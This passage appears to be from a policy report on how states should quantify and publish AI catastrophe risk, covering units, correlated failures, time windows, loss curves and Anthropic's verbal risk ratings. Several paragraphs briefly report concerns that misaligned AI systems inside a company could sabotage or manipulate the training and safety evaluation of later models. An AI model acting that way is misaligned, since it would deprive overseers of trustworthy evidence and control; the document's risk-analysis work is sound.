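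A risk figure per model can miss some uses of that model, as Anthropic's second report, from 14 August 2026, shows. The company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An analyst who estimated the models' risk from their public safeguards would have left out all of those exchanges.

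However, the number of developers is a poor measure of danger. If two companies that each have a yearly risk of 0.5% merge, the average risk per developer for that pair doubles, although the models and users are the same. A state with one large developer will look worse on this measure than a state with ten small ones and the same total risk. Downloadable models are also difficult to account for, because other people can modify and run them, and it isn't obvious whether the original developer's figure should include what those people do.

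### Per deployment

A deployment is a model made available to a particular group of users under particular safeguards, so one model can have several deployments. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests from everyone else. A vetted laboratory using the model without those filters poses a different risk from a member of the public using it with them, and an average for the model would not describe either risk accurately.

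Internal deployments are the easiest to overlook, and a state that counted only released models would leave out the risk from them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about public releases. Internal use may account for most of the risk from some dangers. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, sabotage by misaligned systems will mostly be a concern with models that AI companies use extensively in their own work, because those models could influence how the company trains its next ones.

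Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to count per deployment. A company can end the deployment of a hosted model that proves dangerous, but it cannot recall downloaded copies, and no one knows how many exist. Counting the release as one deployment is simple, but that one deployment may cover a million computers over many years. The release should at least stay in the state's estimate every year for as long as people can use the model to do serious harm, even if the company has stopped offering it.

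Similarly, Fischhoff asks of other technologies how much of a product's life an estimate should cover. An analyst of nuclear power can count the reactor alone or include mining and waste. For AI, the equivalent question is whether the period covered begins with training, internal use or public release, and whether it ever ends.

### Per use

The risk per use can be so small that it sounds negligible. Take a risk of one in a trillion per session, in a world with a billion sessions a day:

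1,000,000,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.365 expected catastrophes a year

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − e^(−0.365), or about 31%. The risk per session would have to fall to about one in 37 trillion to bring the expected number of events down to 0.01 a year.

No one could confirm by testing that the rate is below one catastrophe per trillion sessions. By the same rule of three that applies to years without a catastrophe, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three trillion sessions without a catastrophe. At a billion sessions a day, that would take more than eight years, and companies would replace the models many times in that period.

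A session is also a poor measure of exposure because it can be anything from a question about a recipe to a week of unsupervised work by an AI agent with access to a company's servers. More importantly, almost all sessions are harmless, and the danger of misuse depends on the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues therefore build their estimates from the number of malicious actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

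For example, if 50 groups each make two attempts a year and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the state should expect 0.01 successful attacks a year. Spread over 365 billion sessions, that is about 2.7 in 100 trillion per session. If ordinary people use chatbots twice as much, the risk per session halves, even though the 50 groups are as dangerous as before.

The two units in the electronics standard suggest a better approach. Each attempt at misuse is a demand on the safeguards, so misuse risk can be measured as the chance of failure per attempt. An unsupervised agent could slip out of control at any time, so its risk can be measured per hour of operation. States could use both rates in their models and multiply them by the number of attempts and hours in a year to get a yearly total. They should publish the total, because a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts would probably hold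 through 100 attempts but would fail about 100 times in a million.

### All activity in a state

The best unit for comparing states is the total yearly risk from all AI activity that could harm a state's residents. The invented example below shows why.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Models in use all year | 20 | 4 |
| Per model | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
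| Developers | 5 | 1 |
| Per developer | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Sessions a year | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Per session | 2 in 10 trillion | 10 in 10 trillion |

People in country A face twice as many catastrophes as people in country B, even though B looks two and a half times as risky per developer or per model and five times as risky per session. The smaller units still help explain why. They suggest that A has safer models but uses far more AI, so B might learn something from A's safeguards.

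Mismatched units are fairly easy to spot if states publish the number of models, developers and sessions alongside their risk figures. If a state with 20 models reports a figure about 20 times lower than its neighbour's, a reader should check whether that figure is an average per model.

The total is harder to estimate. A developer can supply a figure for its own model, but only a government can combine the figures for all models, including foreign ones that its residents use or that attackers might use against them. It must also avoid counting the same danger more than once.

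### Adding up models that may fail together

Suppose each of n models has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the models are independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one makes a catastrophe from another no more or less likely. Each model gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

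1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 models each have an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophic event in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the models have different risks, the analyst multiplies together each model's chance of not causing the event that year and subtracts the product from one.

Independence is a strong assumption. Risks from several models are dependent if they tend to happen together because they share a cause. If dependence is complete, so that either all 20 models cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance of at least one catastrophe stays at 1%, the same as for a single model.

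When only part of each model's risk comes from a shared cause, the answer depends on how large that part is. The table assumes that one cause affects all 20 models at once and that the rest of each model's risk is independent.

| Part of each model's risk from the shared cause | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year | Chance that the shared cause strikes | Expected number of models that cause a catastrophe |
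|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Half | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Nine-tenths | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| All | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |

The last column is the same in every row. Dependence makes a year without any catastrophe more likely, but a bad year could be much worse because 20 models could do harm at once. Two states with identical models could report 18% and 1% only because their analysts made different assumptions about dependence, and the state with the lower figure would not be safer. If the models all do harm together, the annual rate also depends on whether the counting rules treat this as one event or 20.

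A shared cause can make several nuclear reactors fail together. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down within days. If each reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, and meltdowns were independent, the chance of three given reactors all melting down in the same year would be one in a trillion.

Frontier models probably have more in common than most reactors do. Developers use similar training methods and data, so they may produce the same hidden flaws. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Problems in one model may also carry over to its successors. Anthropic warns that misaligned systems in an AI company could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence the company uses to assess their safety. Competition can also push several developers to weaken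 their safeguards in the same year.

Risks from different models also share a cause when the same attackers could use any of them. A group that wants help with a weapon needs only one model, so if 20 models could provide that help, adding up 20 estimates of the group's chance of success would count the same attack 20 times. More models still increase the danger somewhat, because attackers can try them in turn to find the one with the weakest safeguards.

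Some dependence comes from the estimates rather than the models. If analysts misjudge how much a chatbot can help an amateur grow a pathogen, their estimates for all 20 models will be off in the same direction. Murray and colleagues describe a similar weakness in attempts to quantify safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Simple methods of combining the arguments often treat them as independent without good reason.

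The 18% figure, which assumes independence, therefore looks too high for most kinds of catastrophe, but there isn't enough evidence to say by how much. A state that starts from estimates per model should publish the result under both extremes, here 1% and 18%, and say where in that range its analysts think the risk lies. Estimating whole scenarios, as Murray and colleagues do, avoids part of the problem, because the analyst counts attackers and their attempts once instead of once per model.

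### One company's share and the whole ecosystem

In February 2026 Anthropic changed the unit on which it bases its safety commitments. Under its previous policy, it had committed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Under its new policy, it starts from the risk from what it calls the ecosystem, meaning all developers together, and separates the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

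Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that dropping this commitment makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also note that the commitment was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think that keeping the commitment and relying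 on that footnote would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. On balance they prefer the new policy because it describes more honestly what the company will do.

Anthropic's argument is partly right about measuring risk. People are exposed to every developer's models, so the total is what matters to them. But it becomes a problem when a developer uses the size of the total to excuse its own contribution. If ten developers each account for 0.001 expected catastrophes a year, the total is 0.01. If each one's risk triples, the total rises to 0.03, yet every developer can still say that it is responsible for only a tenth. Ziosi and colleagues call this kind of gradual, unnoticed increase a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that comparisons with competitors' models can make it worse.

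The figures can be even more misleading if the models are interchangeable. An attacker denied one model could use another, so, as with the but-for test, each of the ten developers could correctly report a marginal risk of zero while the country still faced 0.01 catastrophes a year.

Anthropic's risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. If the company relies heavily on the argument that it adds little risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Under these rules the company still judges its own risk, and an outsider cannot add its results to those of other developers unless they all use the same units.

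Like a company, a state with a tenth of the world's frontier AI activity could argue that shutting all of it down would barely protect its residents, because foreign models would remain available. That may be true and relevant to whether the state should act alone, but its residents still need to know the total risk.

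## Choosing the time window and converting between windows

A total risk figure for all AI activity in a state still needs a time window. At a steady rate, a 1% risk over one year becomes about 10% over ten years, 63% over a century and 100% with no end date. Governments therefore have to agree on a window, or publish enough detail for others to convert their figures.

### Four kinds of window

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month window may suit AI because it fits the yearly business cycle. They add that shorter periods are easier to assess but should have stricter risk limits. They also warn that a twelve-month window could miss a biological attack, because developing the weapon may take several years.

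A window can also cover a product's service life. The European building code EN 1990 defines reliability as a structure's ability to meet its requirements during the service life it was designed for, as Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues explain in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*. This works for buildings because engineers choose the service life in advance, whereas AI companies rarely know how long they will offer a model. Service lives also differ between models. A risk of 0.5% over six months of service is about 1% a year, while a risk of 1% over two years is about 0.5% a year, so the model with the lower risk over its service life is more dangerous while it is in use.

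Forecasting surveys often use a fixed date, such as 2050, which is easy to understand and leaves time for slow projects. However, the window shrinks as the date approaches. If a government says at the start of 2027 that the risk is 5% by the end of 2050, that is about 0.21% a year. If it repeats the same 5% at the start of 2041, the yearly risk has risen to 0.51%.

Some estimates have no end date. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the chance that human extinction, or a similarly complete and permanent loss of welfare, ever happens. They use the hazard rate, which is the rate at which a catastrophe strikes if none has happened yet. Unless this rate eventually falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen. Two states with constant risks of 0.01% and 1% a year would therefore both report 100%.

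If the annual risk of a catastrophe falls over time, an estimate with no end date depends mostly on how fast the risk falls in the distant future. Suppose two analysts both start from 1% a year, but one expects the risk to fall by a tenth each year and the other by a hundredth. Their ten-year estimates are fairly close, at 6.3% and 9.1%. With no end date, their estimates are 9.5% and 63%.

### Release, act and harm

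Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027. That summer a group uses the model to solve a problem with a pathogen, then spends two years producing enough of the pathogen. The group releases it in November 2029, the first victims die in December, and the death toll passes 1,000 in February 2030.

This attack could count toward 2027, 2029 or 2030, depending on whether a state dates it by the model's release, the attack itself or the day the death toll crosses the severity threshold. A state that required the release, the attack and the deaths to fall within the same twelve months would not count it. Each state therefore has to specify which date must fall within its window.

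The release date suits a regulator who wants to know how much harm this year's models will eventually do, but checking the answer could take many years. The date of the act suits police and intelligence services, who are trying to stop attackers, but it is harder to apply to a loss of control, which may have no single starting point. To compare the danger to residents, states should use the date of the harm. The simplest rule is to date an event by its first death, or by the first damage if nobody dies, so that a pandemic lasting three winters has only one date. Later deaths count towards the same event up to an agreed cut-off.

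Koessler and colleagues' objection is strongest when the window is the twelve months after a model's release. If a state instead estimates the harm in each calendar year from all models, old and new, the attack counts toward the 2029 estimate. But the state would still get no warning of the attack from its 2027 estimate, so it also needs a longer window.

### Converting at a constant rate

If catastrophes occur independently at a constant annual rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is

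cumulative probability = 1 − e^(−r × t)

The term e^(−r × t) is the chance of getting through all t years without a catastrophe. To turn a cumulative probability P back into an annual rate, the analyst rearranges the formula:

r = −ln(1 − P) ÷ t

A 1% chance in one year becomes 9.6% over ten years and 26% over thirty. (Using 0.01 as the rate in the formula gives 9.5% over ten years, because that rate is a yearly chance of slightly less than 1%.) Conversely, a 1% chance over thirty years is about 0.034% a year, or one in 3,000.

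| Chance in one year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% | More than 99.9% |

Multiplying the yearly chance by the number of years works well while the result is small. But at 10% a year, it gives 100% over ten years instead of the correct 65%.

Flood experts use this conversion to explain risk to homeowners. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* states that such a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and that a home in the affected zone has a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. *What's Your Flood Risk?*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, gives a one-in-four chance over the same period for homes in high-risk areas.

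Converting can also show that two estimates are closer than they look. In a note to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom cites two figures for human extinction from all causes. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a probability of 0.1% a year. In an informal 2008 poll, mainly of academic experts, the median answer was 19% by the end of the century. Spread evenly over 92 years, 19% comes to 0.23% a year, which is about 2.3 times the Stern Review's assumption, although the unconverted figures differ by a factor of 190.

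The two windows in the British risk register need the same conversion. A 1% chance over two years is 0.5% a year, while a 1% chance over five years is 0.2% a year.

### When the rate changes

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption while models and safeguards keep changing. If an analyst has a separate rate for each year, the formula uses their sum:

cumulative probability = 1 − e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ))

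If the annual rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, it reaches 51.2% in the tenth year, and the ten rates add up to 1.023. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is then 64%, compared with 1% if the rate stays at 0.1%.

Most of that danger comes late. The cumulative probability over the first five years is only 3%, so neither a one-year nor a five-year estimate would look alarming. Converting in the other direction is just as misleading. An analyst who knew only the 64% and assumed a constant rate would put the risk at about 10% a year, a hundred times too high for the first year and five times too low for the last.

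The rate could also rise and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this can happen under good policy, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The choice of window can then change which country looks more dangerous. Suppose country A faces a risk of 1% a year for five years and almost none afterwards, while country B faces 0.6% a year for twenty years. A looks worse over one year, but over twenty years its risk is 4.9% and B's is 11%.

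Trammell and Aschenbrenner use similar reasoning to argue that faster technological development can raise the risk in the short run and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. The simplest version of their argument assumes all technologies speed up together. They also give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures don't, and a catastrophe becomes certain. A government that wanted to justify faster development could cite the long-run figure and leave out the yearly one, which is another reason to publish both.

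### State risks and transition risks

Some dangers don't build up year by year. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with distinguishing state risks, which come from being in a particular situation, from transition risks (also called step risks), which come from moving into a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk, since the chance of one is higher by 2030 than by 2029. The total risk from a transition doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. The article names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

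In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who forgoes the operation faces a small risk of death every day, which adds up over the months, while one who has it faces a much larger risk once, during surgery.

A yearly average makes little sense for a one-time risk like the surgery. If the transition to superintelligence carries a single 10% risk of catastrophe, the average is 1% a year over a ten-year window and 0.1% over a hundred-year window, but neither figure describes the danger in any actual year. Applying the constant-rate formula to the 1% figure over a century would give 63%, although the total risk is only 10%.

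A state could also keep a transition risk out of its estimate by choosing a window that closes just before the transition. If its analysts expect superintelligence in 2037, an estimate that runs to the end of 2036 could be close to zero. Delaying the transition by a few years would have the same effect on the estimate, whether or not it made anyone safer. In Bostrom's model, delay reduces the risk because safety research gradually lowers the chance of failure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a different model, by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. In that model, changing the date of a round doesn't change its risk. Analysts should therefore publish the date they expect for the transition and say whether they think the risk depends on that date.

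AI misuse behaves more like a state risk than a transition risk, because terrorists could misuse a model in any year that it is available. Bostrom also concedes that superintelligence may arrive through a series of gradual advances rather than a single launch. If each advance carries its own small risk, a yearly rate becomes reasonable again.

A state can estimate the recurring risk and the one-time risk separately and then combine them. If misuse carries a 0.5% risk each year, a transition that will happen within the decade carries a single 10% risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years is 0.995^10 × 0.9, or about 86%. The ten-year risk is therefore about 14%.

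### Catastrophes that can happen only once

In the example of the doubling rate, the ten annual rates add up to 1.02 expected catastrophes. That makes sense for attacks that kill 1,000 people, since a country could suffer two or three of them in a decade. But humanity can go extinct only once, so the expected number of extinctions is the same as the probability of extinction, 0.64. The same is true of any catastrophe that would lead governments to shut down every frontier model for good the first time it happened.

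This makes a figure for a distant year ambiguous. In the example, the chance of a catastrophe in the tenth year is 40% if there has been none in the first nine. Seen from the start, the chance that the first catastrophe will come in the tenth year is only 24%, because there is a 40% chance that one will have happened by then. Analysts can add up the yearly chances as seen from the start, which come to 64% over the ten years. Adding the chances that assume no earlier catastrophe would give too high a total.

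### Estimates that depend on a capability

Some of the most alarming estimates apply only if AI reaches a certain level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Adler points out in a review of the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that its central argument depends on someone building superintelligence, so the argument doesn't apply if progress stops before then.

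To turn a conditional estimate into an overall one, an analyst multiplies it by the chance that the condition comes true, then adds the risk in the case where it doesn't. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI reaches some dangerous capability by the end of 2036. The risk of a catastrophe by that date is 25% if it does and 1% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 1% = 10.6%

Two governments could agree on every number in the calculation and still publish different figures, one 25% and the other 10.6%. Phrases such as "if AGI is developed" or "given advanced AI" beside a figure may indicate this kind of mismatch.

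The risk within the window also depends on when AI reaches the capability. If that happens in December 2036, hardly any time is left in the window for a catastrophe. The 25% therefore has to be an average over all possible arrival dates, not the risk over the ten years after the capability arrives.

### What building codes publish

Structural engineers have long had to choose between yearly and lifetime figures, and EN 1990 gives both. The table below converts the standard's minimum targets, as listed in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, into chances of failure.

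| Type of building | In one year | In fifty years | Fifty-year figure ÷ one-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings that people rarely enter | 13 in a million | 480 in a million | 36 |
| Homes and offices | 1.3 in a million | 72 in a million | 56 |
| Grandstands and concert halls | 0.1 in a million | 8.5 in a million | 85 |

At a constant rate, the fifty-year figure would be almost exactly 50 times the one-year figure. Rounding explains at least part of the difference. Engineers set these targets using a reliability index. JCSS's *Reliability*, a guide from an international committee on structural safety, defines the index by converting the probability of failure into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. For homes and offices, the index is 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty. These values are rounded to one decimal place, and a change of 0.1 in the index changes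 the probability by about a third.

Publishing estimates for two windows lets readers check whether a government expects the risk to change over time. If it reported an AI risk of 0.1% for the next year and 10% for the next ten years, readers could see that it expected the danger to grow or to come mainly from a later transition, and could ask why.

Mixing up time windows can cause large errors. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* reports that the US standard for ordinary buildings has a reliability index of 3.0, corresponding to an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000. On the JCSS definition, an index of 3.0 means a probability of 135 in 100,000. The two figures agree only if the index covers about fifty years, over which 3 in 100,000 a year adds up to 150 in 100,000. A reader who took the index as annual would overstate the yearly risk by a factor of 45.

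For earthquakes, the US standard aims for a 1% chance of collapse in fifty years in most places, according to ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*. That 1% is more than 300 times the annual target of 3 in 100,000, but it covers fifty years. Converted to an annual figure, it is 20 in 100,000, about seven times as high. The two targets also cover different kinds of failure.

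### Which figures a state should report

A state that can publish only two figures should give the probability of a catastrophe in the coming calendar year and the cumulative probability over the next ten years, with start and end dates for both. The yearly figure is easier to check against events and to compare with the risk of other emergencies. The ten-year figure covers a long enough period to include a weapons project that takes several years and at least some of the transitions that forecasters worry about.

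Two figures can still leave out a lot. The table below uses invented numbers. Each entry is the chance, as of the start of 2027, that a country's first catastrophe will happen in the given period.

| Country | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032–2036 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady risk | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| B: rising risk | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 7.5% | 10% |
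| C: transition in 2030 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |

All three countries have the same ten-year risk, but A looks ten times as dangerous as the other two if we compare only 2027. B and C have the same risk in 2027 (0.1%) and over ten years (10%), but C has only three years to prepare for most of its risk.

A yearly series with dates therefore loses the least information. Readers can add up the entries to get the risk for a longer window, but they cannot recover the yearly entries from a ten-year total without guessing how the risk changes over time. A series also makes it harder for a state to hide a dangerous year by averaging it with safe ones.

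The publication date also matters because, as Bostrom notes, new evidence can change probabilities. If a state publishes a new series every year, readers can compare its 2027 and 2028 estimates for the year 2030 to see how far its analysts have changed their minds. With a single figure for "by 2050", a fall could mean that the danger had shrunk or only that less time was left.

The main drawback is false precision. Few analysts could defend the difference between 0.4% for 2029 and 0.7% for 2030, and nobody can predict the year of a transition with much confidence. An analyst who thinks a transition is equally likely in any year from 2029 to 2033 should spread the transition's risk over all five years. A state can combine later years into one entry, as the table does for 2032 to 2036, and give a range instead of a single number.

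## Choosing the form of the result: probability, expected loss, curve or category

States can agree on the event, the unit and the time window and still publish results that nobody can compare. One might report a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe, another 20 expected deaths a year, a third an exceedance curve and a fourth the word "low". The curve is the only one of the four from which analysts can work out the others.

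### The chance of passing a threshold

A single probability is the easiest result to understand, and ministers can compare it with the likelihood of a flood or a pandemic. But it does not show how far an event exceeds the threshold. In the first section's table of invented figures, country B's yearly chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is only one and a half times country A's, but two-thirds of such events in B would kill at least 10,000 people, compared with a quarter in A.

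States also have to say whether the threshold applies to a single event or to a year's total. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims about yearly totals, such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". Ten unconnected attacks that kill 150 people each would pass a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year, but none would count as an event with 1,000 deaths. For cybercrime, where losses come from many small attacks, a state that used yearly totals could report a near certainty while one that used single events reported almost no risk.

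### Expected loss

To calculate expected loss, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of each possible event by the harm it would do, then adds up the results. This accounts for severity without needing a threshold, and the totals for different scenarios can be added together. Dividing the expected loss by the population gives the average risk per person. If a state expects 100 deaths a year, that risk is one in 50,000 with a population of 5 million and one in 14 million with a population of 1.4 billion.

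The drawback is that very different dangers can have the same expected loss:

- 10% a year × 1,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year
- 0.001% a year × 10 million deaths = 100 expected deaths a year

Over ten years, the first state has a 65% chance of at least one such event, and the second has a 0.01% chance. The first state needs hospital beds and rescue teams. The second will almost certainly have no such event, but it may not survive one as a functioning state.

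Expected loss can also depend heavily on the largest event the analyst considers. Suppose a state expects 0.001 events a year with at least 1,000 deaths, and the rate of events above a given death toll falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, close to the exponent for interstate wars. If the analyst caps the toll of any event at a million deaths, the expected loss is about 62 deaths a year. With a cap of 100 million, it is about 630. For any exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss keeps growing as the cap rises. Each state therefore has to publish its cap, because two states with identical curves up to a million deaths could report figures that differ by a factor of ten if they chose different caps.

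The invented table has the same problem in its last row, which covers events with at least 10,000 deaths and has no upper limit. If every event kills only the minimum number for its row, expected deaths are about 8 a year for country A and 21 for country B, and the last row accounts for 65% of A's total and 94% of B's. If A's events in that row killed 100,000 people on average, they alone would account for 50 expected deaths a year, and A would look more dangerous than B if B's events stayed at their minimums.

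### Curves and limit lines

An exceedance curve keeps the information that the other forms discard. But two curves may cross, as those of countries A and B do, and then neither country is plainly safer. Regulators who want a yes-or-no answer draw a limit line on the F-N curve, and a site passes if its whole curve stays below the line.

Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so that each step multiplies the number by ten, and the limit

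F = C ÷ N^k

appears as a straight line. C sets its height and k its slope. If k is 1, the limit for events with ten times as many deaths is ten times stricter. If k is 2, it is a hundred times stricter. The choice of k expresses a view about large accidents. A curve that runs exactly along a line with a slope of 1 has the same expected deaths from events that kill 10 to 100 people as from events that kill 100 to 1,000. With a slope of 2, each tenfold step up in size may contribute only a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before. A regulator who chooses the steeper line is treating one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

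The table below tests the two invented countries against two invented limits, which allow the same frequency at 100 deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Country A | Country B | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.000006 |

Country A stays within the first limit in every row, and country B exceeds it only at 10,000 deaths, where its frequency is more than three times the limit. Both countries exceed the second limit at 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

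Real limits differ far more than these. In one survey, the maximum allowed frequency of accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged across jurisdictions from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Differences in slope can account for much of a gap like this. If two limit lines both allow one fatal accident per 1,000 years, the line with a slope of 1 allows an accident with 1,000 deaths once in a million years, and the line with a slope of 2 allows one once in a billion years. The steeper line would also have to start 100 times lower to reach one in 100 billion.

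Because of this spread, two governments with the same curve could give opposite answers on whether their country's AI risk is "within limits", so that answer is not enough to report on its own. Most F-N limits also cover a single site, such as a chemical plant, so a state that applied one to all its AI activity would be using a limit meant for something much smaller.

### Categories and words

Many governments will prefer a category to a number, because a category looks less precise and is easier to defend. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a compromise: a ten-level risk matrix that combines bands of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with bands of likelihood that have stated odds. Murray and colleagues describe it as semi-quantitative. The bands span orders of magnitude. To choose a likelihood band, the analyst multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability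 exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. If these are 50%, 2% and 1%, the result is 0.01%.

Because the bands have published edges, two states that use the scale mean the same thing by a given level. But the bands lose detail. If a band ran from 0.1% to 1%, risks of 0.11% and 0.9% would get the same level, while risks of 0.9% and 1.1% would get different ones. States also can't add levels together. Ten scenarios in that band could have a combined risk of anywhere from about 1% to almost 10%, but a state that published only the highest level among its scenarios would report the 0.1% to 1% band whatever the total.

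Ratings in words without odds are much harder to compare. Anthropic's are a useful example because the company has changed one of them. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats without giving a probability for any of them. It called the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage by Anthropic's models and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

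Anthropic put a rough number on severity. The sabotage it worries about most would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%, from 2% to 3%, for instance. The company reasons that such sabotage would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself. This is an expected-loss calculation, but it does not estimate how likely the sabotage is.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the successor to the sabotage category, to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explained the change again in September. The company wrote that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The new rating therefore reflects lower confidence more than a higher estimate of the risk. News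 readers could easily miss this, because Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* gave the cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change, but its headline suggested that the danger itself had grown.

The system card gives no probability for "low" or "very low" either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the August report's definitions of terms such as "severe", "pervasive" and "known" misalignment, and none of the definitions is numerical. Readers can't tell from these definitions whether the step from "very low" to "low" is a doubling or a hundredfold increase.

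The August argument is nevertheless structured as a calculation. According to thezvi, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm left after mitigation. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gives these terms in words, describing one kind of misalignment as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from it. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 0.01%, that term alone will make their results differ by a factor of 100.

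Even when risks are rated in words, the overall rating cannot be lower than the rating for any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and thezvi points out that this alone means the overall rating cannot be "very low". The same check works on a national report. If a government rates biological attacks as "moderate" but AI risk as a whole as "low", it has either made a mistake or used the words in two senses.

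When two assessors put a risk in the same category, that is only weak evidence that they agree on its size. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were "low", but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If METR and Anthropic had each published a probability, readers could see whether their disagreement over capability extended to the level of risk.

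### A worked method for yearly losses

The fullest attempt to put numbers on AI risk comes from the research organisation SaferAI, which published its general method in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one, they multiplied the four factors already mentioned in the discussion of risk per use:

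expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The groups make 200 attempts a year and succeed four times on average, so the expected loss is $40 million a year.

The researchers first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They estimated the chance of success step by step, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics such as getting into a network and running malicious code. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. This link to test scores is the most useful part of the method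 for governments, because analysts can update the estimate for each new model without starting again.

Small changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in expected loss. In the invented example, AI might bring in 25% more groups, let each make 50% more attempts, double their chance of success and increase the damage by 20%. The yearly loss would then be 4.5 times as high, rising from $40 million to $180 million.

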